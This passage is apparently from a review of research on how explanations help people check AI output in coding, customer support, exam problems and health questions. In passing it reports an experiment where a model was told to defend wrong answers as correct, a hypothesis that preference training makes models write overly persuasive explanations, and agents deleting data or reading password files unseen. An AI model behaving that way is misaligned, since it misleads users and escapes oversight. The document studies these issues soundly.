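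Few engineers had used such tools by then, so the researchers chose scenario-based design, in which people respond to a story about someone using a system. The story was about Alex, an engineer whose team is starting to work with an AI tool. The code in it came from real models, and one translation contained a subtle bug, which the workshop leader pointed out. A workshop lasted about an hour:

1. Participants imagined themselves as Alex and wrote down everything they would want to ask about the AI.
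2. They grouped similar questions, thinking aloud as they did so.
3. They each cast up to three votes for the most important questions and explained their choices.
4. They commented on rough designs for four explanation features.

The method is also question-driven, in that the researchers treated each question as a sign of something the tool should explain. They sorted the questions using a bank of typical ones that Liao and colleagues compiled in 2020 for AI systems that support decisions, and a similar list by Lim and Dey.

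The questions fell into 11 kinds. The most common kind, about 16% of all questions, was about what input the model could work from and how specific a request had to be. The next most common were about what the tool could produce, how it worked in general, how well it performed, and how to change a request to get better code. Participants asked less often about control over the tool, why it had produced a particular output, its training data, its system requirements and impact, its limitations, and what would happen if the input changed.

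"Why did it write this?" ranked only seventh, and people mostly asked it when an output surprised them or looked wrong. But people new to a tool naturally ask what it can do, so the ranking may not reflect what engineers who use one every day want to know.

The four features got these reactions:

- **Documentation of the model.** Participants most often wanted examples of inputs with the outputs they had led to.
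- **A wavy underline beneath lines the model was unsure of.** They also wanted to know why it was unsure, to see alternatives, and to run just that piece of code.
- **A display of attention weights.** They expected it to teach them which part of a request to change.
- **Information about how teammates used the tool.** They wanted to hear about common errors, and to know whether a colleague or the AI had written a given piece of code.

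All four were mock-ups, so Sun and colleagues learned what participants expected to be helpful, but not whether it would have helped them find a bug. One participant wondered how learning to phrase requests for the AI differed from learning a programming language.

### When an agent writes the whole change

A coding agent takes a task, edits many files, runs commands and often submits a pull request, which is a proposed change that somebody reviews before it joins the shared code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use such agents in August and September 2026 and asked what would make developers give agents more freedom. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, 35% mentioned agents that show what they are doing and why, 34% mentioned limits on what agents may do, and 19% mentioned ways to undo mistakes.

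Several of the needs from 2022 remain. The 56 experienced developers in *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) particularly wanted confidence scores, thresholds for those scores, and control over response length. People also still have to work out how to ask for what they want. In Tang and colleagues' analysis of 11,579 sessions, described in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went. How the model generally works, which ranked third in 2022, barely comes up in these newer answers, perhaps partly because the researchers asked about other things.

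Agents create a new need to explain actions as well as code. An agent can delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving a trace in the finished code. Yet only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did. Raw logs are hard to read, and *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) tests a system that turns them into structured explanations. In its human evaluation, these explanations did better than those from a general-purpose language model.

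Reviewers seem to give the agent's own account little weight. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. One question was what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it:

| What convinces the reviewer | Written by a person | Written by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
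| Reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation from the author, or for AI from the person who prompted it or the description | 15.9% | 8.8% |

The drop for explanations could be due to chance, but other answers point the same way. When reviewers ranked eight activities by time spent, working out the intent from the description ranked lower for AI-written changes than for human ones, and running the code ranked higher. The share who would ask for clarification of difficult logic fell from 70.9% to 50.0%. One respondent complained that with generated code "there's no author intent to appeal to". As in 2022, reviewers did want to know who had written what. The share who would find a summary of the AI-generated parts especially useful rose from 11.7% to 35.6%. Rahman and colleagues relied on what reviewers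 said they do and did not watch them review.

In an earlier study of developers working with an agent, *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), participants preferred to read the code and ranked detailed explanations of code changes as the least important of the agent's features. Engineers may still find some explanations useful, but this suggests that a paragraph of prose about code often adds little for someone who can read it. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a more useful kind of explanation. An agent that changes a function should state which duplication it removed, which project convention it followed, which tests protect the behaviour and what risk remains, rather than claim that the change was "for readability". A reviewer can look up the first three items in a few minutes.

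### A function that counts the wrong thing

One piece of code that Sun and colleagues showed to participants had a name and a description that promised to count prime numbers, but it only tested whether a single number was prime. A shortened version that returns its count hides the mistake better:

```python
def count_primes(n):
    """Return the number of primes up to n."""
    count = 0
    for i in range(2, n):
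        if n % i == 0:
            count += 1
    return count
```

The loop goes through the whole numbers from 2 to n − 1, and the condition `n % i == 0` is true when i divides n exactly, so the function counts divisors of n. For n = 10 it counts two divisors, 2 and 5, and returns 2, but there are four primes up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. It runs without an error message, and 2 doesn't look absurd.

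A careful engineer would catch this by reading seven lines. But suppose the function is in a pull request that touches forty files, and she can choose among several explanations.

| Explanation on offer | What she would probably see | Does it expose the error? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's summary of its intention | "Goes through the numbers up to n and counts the primes" | No |
| Underlining of uncertain lines | Nothing, because loops like this are very common | No |
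| Attention weights | Heavy weight on the word "primes" | No |
| The value of `count` at each step, for n = 10 | It rises at 2 and 5 | Only if she notices that 3 and 7 are missing |
| The value of `count` at each step, for n = 12 | It rises at 2, 3, 4 and 6 | Yes, because 4 and 6 are not prime |
| A test based on the request | It expects 4 for n = 10 and gets 2 | Yes |
| A test that the agent made by recording the function's own result | It expects 2 for n = 10 and gets 2 | No |

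The underline fails because a model's probabilities reflect how expected a piece of text is, and a familiar loop is expected even where it is wrong for the task. The last row gives one reason to be wary of a list of passing tests. Rahman and colleagues note that a generated test may repeat a wrong assumption in the code it is supposed to check.

An explanation could reveal the error if it described what the code does instead of what it was meant to do. A workshop participant in 2022 suggested that the tool should state exactly what its code does, so that the user could compare this with the request. The description "Counts the numbers between 2 and n − 1 that divide n" would reveal the mistake, and the user could confirm it by checking the fifth line. She would not need to trust the model's account of its own reasoning, which is often unreliable.

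None of these explanations covers why the model made the mistake. It may have followed the usual test for whether one number is prime, which looks for divisors in the same way. The reason would interest the model's developers, but she can repair the function without knowing it.

### Answers that support staff pass on

Support staff have a similar task but fewer ways to test the output. *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with two workshops for customer support workers. In the first, 13 IT support staff and managers checked ChatGPT's answers to technical problems. Like engineers, they tried the suggested steps, and they found multiple errors. For example, they pointed out that the right steps depend on whether the customer is using a browser, an app or a phone. In the second, 12 people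 saw answers with additional information. They found sources and alternative answers useful but wanted more guidance on prompting the system, which was also a common need among the engineers in 2022.

The researchers then built a prototype for a mobile phone company's support desk. It searches 191 help pages, articles and forum posts, and gives the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer. Around the answer it offers seven features:

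- links to the sources
- colours that mark the most important phrases
- similar cases
- suggestions for further prompts
- missing details that would change the answer
- a confidence score
- the steps by which the system arrived at the answer

Eight experienced users of generative AI tried the prototype while imagining a problem with their own phones. None of them worked in support, so their reactions are only weak evidence of what support staff would do.

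Sources were the feature they could use most directly. They wanted clickable links, each with the relevant passage beside it and a sign of whether the source was internal or external, and they were wary of forum posts. They liked the list of steps but found it too vague. They found the similar cases cluttered, and the missing details confused several people. Some needed the explanations themselves explained and asked for this.

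The confidence score was almost always high. One participant feared that it would encourage blind trust, and others wanted to see it only when the system was unsure. The score measured how similar pieces of text were, not whether the answer was correct, so an answer based on a help page for the wrong phone could score well if it closely matched the customer's question.

Some participants also compared alternative answers, doubting the original if the answers differed and trusting it more if they matched. Disagreement is a good reason to look further, but agreement is weaker evidence because all the answers may rely on the same outdated page.

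Support staff can check an answer by following a link to a help page, much as an engineer can check code by running a test. The link is weaker evidence than the test, which shows what the code does with a given input. The help page only shows what the company wrote, perhaps before the last update, and support staff usually can't try the steps on the customer's phone.

### Does a good explanation mainly make checking cheap?

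*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that when an AI system advises a person on a decision, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. In the paper's maze example, a person told only that there is a way through must either trust the system or solve the maze, but if the system also draws the route, the person can check it within seconds by following the line.

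Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier experiments, each testing whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in the five comparisons where explanations allowed people to verify the answer. The other 24 mostly used explanations of which features or words had influenced the AI, and none clearly showed an explanation producing this benefit. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the experiments' results, which were already public, may have influenced those decisions.

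They conclude that faithfulness to the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant for such decisions, though it may matter for debugging the model. This fits the prime-counting example, where the engineer needs true statements about the code but not about the model.

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) tests the idea more directly, in an experiment with 17 programmers who had to choose among AI suggestions. One group's editor showed the value of each variable next to the code as it ran. The other group could get the same values only by adding print statements and running the code again. Six people, all in the second group, failed to judge the suggestions properly. Three of them accepted code that mishandled ties when looking for the most common pair of letters in a text. The other three ran out of time before settling on a suggestion in a task with a table of data. Both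 groups could check the code, so the difference probably came from how much effort checking took. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain.

There is similar evidence from support work. Reinhard and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from an AI. Sources made people rely less on the wrong answers.

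More explanation is not always better, however. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people with programming experience judged nine real code changes with advice from an AI reviewer. Participants agreed with the AI 67% of the time when it only recommended accepting or rejecting the change, 89% when it also gave reasons, and 77% when it added detailed explanations attached to particular lines. Trust was highest with the detailed explanations. Every recommendation matched the project's actual decision, so the most trusted version did not lead to the most correct decisions. The gap between 89% and 77% may be due to chance, and a fault in the random assignment makes it harder to interpret. Because the AI was never wrong, the experiment can't show which version would help people catch a bad recommendation.

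Code is also harder to verify than a maze, because a passing test shows only what happens with that input, while a valid route proves there is a way through. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) makes verification easier for bug reports by explaining a bug as conditions that software can run and check automatically, though someone still has to decide whether they are the right conditions.

Engineers need to know more than whether the code works. In the live programming experiment, participants cared more about whether code was short and readable when they expected people to reuse it, and runtime values don't show either quality. Reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues worried about duplicated code and about who would maintain it. Ease of checking is a good standard for explanations of whether an output is correct, but a reviewer may also need the reason for a design and the name of someone responsible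 for it.

### Volume, time and lost skill

At two minutes per check, a reviewer with 150 checks in a day would spend five hours on them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

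Permission requests add to the load. An agent may ask the developer to approve a command before running it, and the developer must then predict its effects. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to do this for four of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and propose that agents preview the effects of an action in a similar way. They have not tested whether this would help, and it may simply be that careful people both read diffs and take care over approvals.

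Support staff are also short of time. One of the eight people who tried the support prototype said there was no time to check the details, even though no customer was waiting. Participants wanted explanations to appear when they pressed a button, instead of all at once. This would reduce reading, but people would then check only the answers they already suspected and miss the most dangerous errors, which arouse no suspicion.

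Checking also takes knowledge. Someone can spot the faulty function from the step-by-step values for n = 12 only if they know that 4 and 6 are not prime, and the equivalent knowledge for a payroll system or a hospital database takes years to learn. Wu and colleagues repeat a warning from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that people get less practice at catching failures when a system fails less often. Better agents could leave their users worse at checking, however good the explanations are. The survey did not measure whether developers had lost skills, but 51% said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

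## People who cannot check the answer themselves: the exam problem experiment

A school-leaver who asks a chatbot for the value of a difficult integral often has no independent way to check the answer. She can follow the working but can't solve the problem herself, so she has little except the explanation to help her decide whether to believe the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how well different explanations serve people in this position.

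### Eight problems, four wrong answers

The problems came from JEE-Bench, a collection of hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The researchers recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw eight problems, each with an AI's answer. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four varied at random.

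For each problem, participants first said whether they knew the answer, might find it with more time, or could not solve it. Then they saw the AI's answer and judged whether it was correct. They earned a fixed payment plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, so accepting every answer would earn the same bonus as rejecting every answer.

There were 25 people in each of five conditions, which differed in what came with the answer:

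- nothing
- the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1
- a summary of that trace by GPT-4o-mini, similar to what commercial chatbots show
- a one-sided explanation by DeepSeek-V3 of why the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation by DeepSeek-V3, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not

DeepSeek-V3 received each problem with R1's answer and had not solved the problems itself. In the one-sided condition, it was also instructed to explain why that answer was correct, even when R1 was wrong.

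One of the problems was to find the value of

∫ x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) dx, from −π/2 to π/2

R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2 from four options. The one-sided explanation pairs each x with −x. Because 1/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) sum to 1, the denominator disappears, leaving the integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2. Integrating by parts twice then gives the answer. A reader who has forgotten integration by parts can follow the first half but has to take the second on trust.

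### How many wrong answers people caught

The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy is the share of all their judgements that were correct. Since half the answers were right and half were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers that people caught. It follows that

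share of wrong answers caught = 2 × accuracy − recall

For the two-sided explanation, that is 2 × 60.4 − 67.7, or about 53%.

| What came with the answer | Recall | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.9% | 47% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 42% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 45% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 48% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
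| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 53% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The paper separately reports how many wrong answers people accepted, and those figures agree with the derived column to within about a point.

Tossing a coin would score about 50% in every column, and people who saw only the answer did hardly better. People who saw the trace or the one-sided explanation accepted about three quarters of the right answers but also more than half of the wrong ones. Only people who saw the two-sided explanation caught more than half of the wrong answers.

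False trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw only the answer, and every kind of explanation lowered it. Yet Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation. In a footnote, they attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations helped.

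The confusion arises because false trust is a share of what people accept. At the rates in the table, people who see 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones without explanations accept 61 right ones and 53 wrong ones, so about 46% of what they accept is wrong. With one-sided explanations, they accept 75 right ones and 58 wrong ones, and the share falls to 44%. The share falls even though they accept five more wrong answers, because they also accept 14 more right ones. For someone who will act on the answers, the number of wrong answers accepted matters at least as much as the share, and that number was highest with one-sided explanations.

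The case against traces is weaker, because people caught about as many errors with a trace as with the answer alone, and they accepted many more right answers. The paper describes the two-sided explanation as the only condition in which people both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone, but people also did both with the summary, by a small margin.

### How far 125 people can settle it

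Each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, four from each person. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted all overlap, at 37% to 57% with the two-sided explanation, 48% to 67% with the one-sided explanation, and 44% to 64% with the answer alone.

A regression that accounts for differences between people and between problems gives a somewhat clearer picture. It makes twelve comparisons, testing the two-sided explanation against each of the other conditions on accuracy, wrong answers accepted and right answers accepted. Two were statistically significant. People judged more accurately with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone, and they accepted fewer wrong answers with it than with the one-sided explanation. With twelve comparisons, one significant result could easily occur by chance. The regression also doesn't compare traces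 or one-sided explanations with no explanation, which is the comparison behind the headline claim.

Accuracy also varied with how much people knew. Among those who thought they might solve a problem given time, accuracy was 64% with the two-sided explanation and 47% with the answer alone. Among those who said they could not solve it, the group the experiment is mainly about, accuracy was 59% with the trace, 57% with either the summary or the two-sided explanation, and 47% with the answer alone. People who said they knew the answer did worst with the two-sided explanation, at 62%, compared with 80% when they saw only the AI's answer. These subgroups are too small to rank the formats reliably, but the results give little reason to think that one format is best for everyone.

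The models are also old. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and the other two in 2024, and current models solve far more problems of this kind. This doesn't distort the share of wrong answers, which the researchers fixed at half, but it may affect the kind of errors. A stronger model's remaining mistakes are probably subtler, and its arguments for them would probably be more skilful. Its arguments against them might also be better, so it is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

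### Sources, contradictions and length

The experiment on explanations and sources that Reinhard and colleagues cite had more participants. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Half of the AI's answers were wrong here too. Each person saw answers with an explanation, with three links, with both and with neither. They could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

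| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without help, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made them accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Yet false trust, calculated from these figures, fell from 54% to 51% with an explanation, so the measure behaves here as it did with the exam problems.

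Sources on their own made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation removed much of the protection against wrong answers, perhaps because a satisfying explanation gives people less reason to open a link. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but ignored them, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links in this experiment were also all real and relevant, and links from a chatbot often aren't. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support, which is a reason not to expect the same benefit from every list of links.

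Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The answer to the Brazil question was yes, but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the gap. Most people missed the Brazil error, although a reader who knows nothing about South America can catch it by dividing one number by another.

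In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were correct. Such estimates can be scored by how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

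The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. People were most confident after a long explanation, less confident after a short one, and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference too small to mean much.

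The wording of the uncertainty did help. Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, for example "I am not sure" when that probability was low. With these responses, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely. But their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve, because knowing that option A is probably wrong does not show which of the others is right. Such a warning is useful mainly to someone who can then ask a teacher or look the question up.

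### What people like

After each exam problem, Palod and colleagues asked whether the AI's reasoning had helped the participant understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. These were among the clearest differences in the experiment, and they are awkward for anyone who evaluates explanations by asking users. The favourite came from a model that had not produced the answer and had no information about how R1 had reached it. The traces came last, although they were the only texts that R1 wrote on the way to its answers. (They may still not be faithful accounts of what it did.)

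People also judged answers less accurately when they found a trace helpful. They accepted 87% of the answers and were right in 56% of their judgements, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't find it helpful. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people rated on a seven-point scale how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no sources scored 5.52 on average when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

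Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, studied preferences alone. In 2022, 698 people in the United States each read about an automated decision, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis, a late arrival predicted by a driving app or a film recommendation. They then ranked six explanations of it, which the researchers had written themselves:

- a complete explanation, which covers every factor
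- a counterfactual one, which describes what would have led to a different outcome
- a contrast with another person who got the opposite outcome
- a contrast with the same person's earlier situation
- a brief comparison with someone who got the same outcome
- a thorough comparison of the same kind

The complete explanation came first overall for trust, usefulness, ease of understanding and general preference. This is a little surprising, since Miller's survey of the psychology of explanation found that people usually want one or two causes and a contrast. Participants found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete version, but they still felt they understood the decision better.

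The ranking changed with the situation. For the refused loan, the counterfactual and the contrast with another person were the most popular. For the late arrival, people rated a contrast with the usual journey (no snow, good traffic) about as highly as the complete explanation. In written comments, 14 people disliked being compared with others, while 17 liked comparisons with people who were typical or similar to them.

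Ahn and Alikhani acknowledge that they measured how well people felt they understood, not how well they actually understood. Another of their results shows why this difference matters. About a fifth of participants justified their rankings by citing particular factors, and they often preferred explanations that named a factor they already believed was important. "Income matters," one wrote about the loan. If the bank's system had relied on something else, an explanation about income would have pleased this person but misled them.

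Preferences are a reasonable guide to wording an explanation that someone has already verified, but they are poor evidence that readers can tell a true explanation from a false one, and relying on them may make the problem worse. Steyvers and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that models may learn to write overly convincing explanations because developers train them on people's rankings of answers, and people prefer longer, more detailed explanations.

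### What the second side costs

Two-sided explanations looked less impressive in an earlier trial. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify, with 16 participants in each condition. Participants who saw a one-sided explanation from ChatGPT judged 74% of the claims correctly, compared with 59% for participants without help. But on claims where the explanation was wrong, those who saw it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for those without help.

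Showing people arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, as it seems to have done with the exam problems. But people who saw both sides were no more accurate overall than those who read ten passages from Wikipedia, who scored 73%. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with about one minute for the one-sided explanation. A reader with enough time may therefore do as well with the original material as with a generated debate about it.

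A model asked to argue both sides must do so even when one side has no good argument. For example, one true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. To argue against it, ChatGPT counted proposals for future missions as visits and wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". A reader can catch the mistake about the moons without knowing any astronomy, but the mistake about the missions is easier to miss.

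The case against the correct answer to the integral has a different weakness. DeepSeek-V3 listed possible slips, such as forgetting a factor of one half or getting a sign wrong, but did not identify any in the solution. Someone who knows calculus can see that none of these objections applies. The school-leaver sees one paragraph for the answer and one against it, and may reasonably conclude that the answer is doubtful. This may partly explain why people accepted 68% of the right answers with the two-sided explanation and 75% with the one-sided one.

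That loss matters less when half of the answers are wrong, but most systems that people use are right far more often. If 900 of 1,000 answers were right, and people accepted and rejected them at the same rates as in the experiment, two-sided explanations would lead them to catch about 11 more of the 100 wrong answers than one-sided explanations would, but also to reject about 66 more of the 900 right ones. That is roughly six right answers lost for each extra error caught. People would probably become less suspicious of a system that was usually right, which would change both numbers. Two-sided explanations may still be worth using for a question about medication, but probably not for a practice problem, where rejecting a right answer wastes ten minutes.

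The two-sided explanation also gives people more to read, with a limit of 250 words per side compared with 250 words for the whole one-sided explanation. Ahn and Alikhani warn that explanations with contrasting outcomes take more mental effort, and that people who already skip explanations are unlikely to work through more demanding ones. An interface could show the case against an answer only when the model's internal probability is low, though none of these experiments tested that.

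### Persuasive but not valid

The school-leaver has to decide whether to accept the answer. A one-sided explanation covers only why the answer is right, which assumes what she is trying to find out. If the answer is wrong, the explanation must contain a false statement or a step that does not follow, so it is not valid for anyone. If the answer is right, every line may be true and she may learn some mathematics, but it gives her little help in deciding, because a wrong answer would have come with an equally fluent explanation. The same text could be valid for her teacher, who would notice a bad step.

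An explanation that she could check would serve her better. For the integral, the explanation could say that the curve never rises above 0.5 and the interval is about 3.14 wide, so the area under the curve must be less than 1.6. The four options are roughly 0.47, 4.47, 5.06 and 14.68, and only the first is small enough. She can confirm the height of the curve by plotting it on her phone. Like the route drawn through Fok and Weld's maze, this explanation lets her see for herself that the answer is right, although it does not describe how R1 found the answer or teach her the method. For the many exam problems that have no such shortcut, a link to a textbook solution, or a plain "I am not sure" when the model's own probability is low, would probably help her more than another paragraph of argument.

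## Health questions: patients and clinicians

Suppose a 68-year-old woman has felt pressure in her chest since breakfast and asks a chatbot, "Could this be my heart?" She has only the chatbot's answer to go on, and she could die if it is wrong. Two hours later, a nurse at an urgent-care clinic asks the clinic's AI system nearly the same question to help her decide whether the woman should see a heart specialist that day. The nurse also has an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a blood test on its way, and a physician in the next room.

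A valid explanation for her would be short and would not mention the model: "Pressure like this can come from a heart attack. Nobody can rule that out without an ECG and a blood test, so call an ambulance now." She could safely act on it even if the model had written it for poor reasons, because calling an ambulance needlessly does far less harm than leaving a heart attack untreated.

Most health questions leave more time, and people then have to decide whether a chatbot is the right place to ask.

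### Reading about the risks

Chatbots usually carry a one-line warning such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller information about the risks would serve people better. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed the answers of 500 adults in the United States. A baseline group of 116 saw only the one-line warning, while the other 384 first read a set of cards that each named a risk, showed a chatbot conversation and explained what was wrong with the reply. In one example, a user asks how to prepare to start a family with a partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

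Some people read cards about the risks of language models in general, and others read cards about risks that researchers had identified for health. In each group, some people's cards also explained how the models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities and that their sources are hard to trace.

Everyone then saw the same five conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2. In one, a person whose blood test result mentions pre-diabetes, and whose appointment is two weeks away, asks what the word means. The chatbot replies that the blood sugar is above normal but too low for type 2 diabetes, that many people never develop the disease, and that the person should discuss the result with their doctor. Afterwards, participants used five-point scales to rate their trust in language models for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use them.

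| Comparison | Trust | Confidence in deciding when to use a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk cards against the one-line warning | Lower: 2.73 against 3.13 (d = −0.45) | No significant difference: 3.85 against 3.97 |
| Health-specific cards against general ones | Lower (d = −0.26) | No significant difference |
| With an explanation of how models work against without | No significant difference (d = −0.21, p = 0.07) | No significant difference |

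Here d is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread between people. The cards lowered trust by 0.40 points against a spread of about 0.90, which is a moderate effect.

The explanation of how models work may have lowered trust a little, since a second statistical test only barely reached significance, but there was no sign that it helped people decide when to use a model, probably because it applies equally to every answer. A model predicts words from probabilities whether it is right or wrong about pre-diabetes, so knowing this can make people warier in general without helping them judge a particular answer.

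Participants' comments fit this reading. Many wrote that people should verify important information but rarely said what they would verify or how. Some doubted the examples. One wrote, "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used." Another participant took an example about privacy to mean that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people became better at telling good answers from bad ones, so the fall in trust does not show that their judgement improved. The fall was unsurprising because the cards described only risks. Confidence was also close to 4 out of 5 in the baseline group, which left limited room for it to rise. Someone who becomes less sure about when to rely on a chatbot may still have learned something.

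That seems especially likely for people who knew little about AI. Zhou and colleagues measured this knowledge with two questions, including one about how a language model generates text. In the baseline group, people with low scores trusted the models most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered their trust the most and brought them closer to people with high scores. Confidence rose only among people with high scores, and it fell among those who least enjoy analytical thinking. These results come from ten exploratory tests, and only the link between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) remains significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

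The effect also depended on the task. After reading the cards, people leaned further towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help in living with a condition such as arthritis. The shift for mental health support was almost as large but just missed statistical significance, and preferences changed little for advice on healthy living. For companionship, people preferred a language model to a search engine whether or not they had read the cards. Search engines don't offer companionship, so this preference is weak evidence of how seriously people took the risks.

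Zhou and colleagues suggest that warnings should lead to an immediate action, such as checking a professional source, though they did not test this. For the person with the blood test, such a warning might read, "Ask your doctor which test showed this, what the number was and when to repeat it."

### What would change the decision?

The nurse at the clinic needs reasons that concern this particular patient. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, use an invented demonstration about chest pain to argue that a chatbot rarely supplies such reasons in a usable form. It involves no real patients, and its formula is not medical guidance. A nurse called Priya calculates a score:

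s = 1.0 × (ECG abnormal) + 1.0 × (troponin raised) + 0.5 × (over 65) − 1.0 × (clear cause outside the heart)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. If s is at least 2, the patient sees a heart specialist the same day.

Priya's patient is over 65 and has an abnormal ECG, and the laboratory has not yet reported the troponin. The score is 1.0 + 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5, so the patient waits. When the troponin comes back raised, Priya changes one field and the score becomes 2.5. The physician, Dana, asks why the patient is now urgent, and Priya names the ECG and the troponin. This is a good answer because those two findings add up to 2.0, which is enough without the patient's age, and removing either one from the full score leaves 1.5, which is not enough.

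The clinic then adds a chat assistant. Given the same information, it recommends a same-day appointment, citing the patient's age and ECG and treating the troponin as uncertain. Dana asks what would reverse the recommendation. The assistant replies that a normal troponin together with a less worrying ECG could. She asks about changing the troponin alone, and it says that this depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards the appointment. Later, Priya enters the raised troponin, and the recommendation and reasons change, but the staff cannot work out how much that one result contributed to the change.

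The assistant's two answers don't contradict each other, since two changes together may achieve what one alone doesn't. A good cardiologist might also say it depends on the overall picture. But nothing guarantees that the assistant's next recommendation will follow from the reasons it has just given. As a result, Priya cannot predict how a new test result would change the recommendation, and Dana has no fixed rule to dispute.

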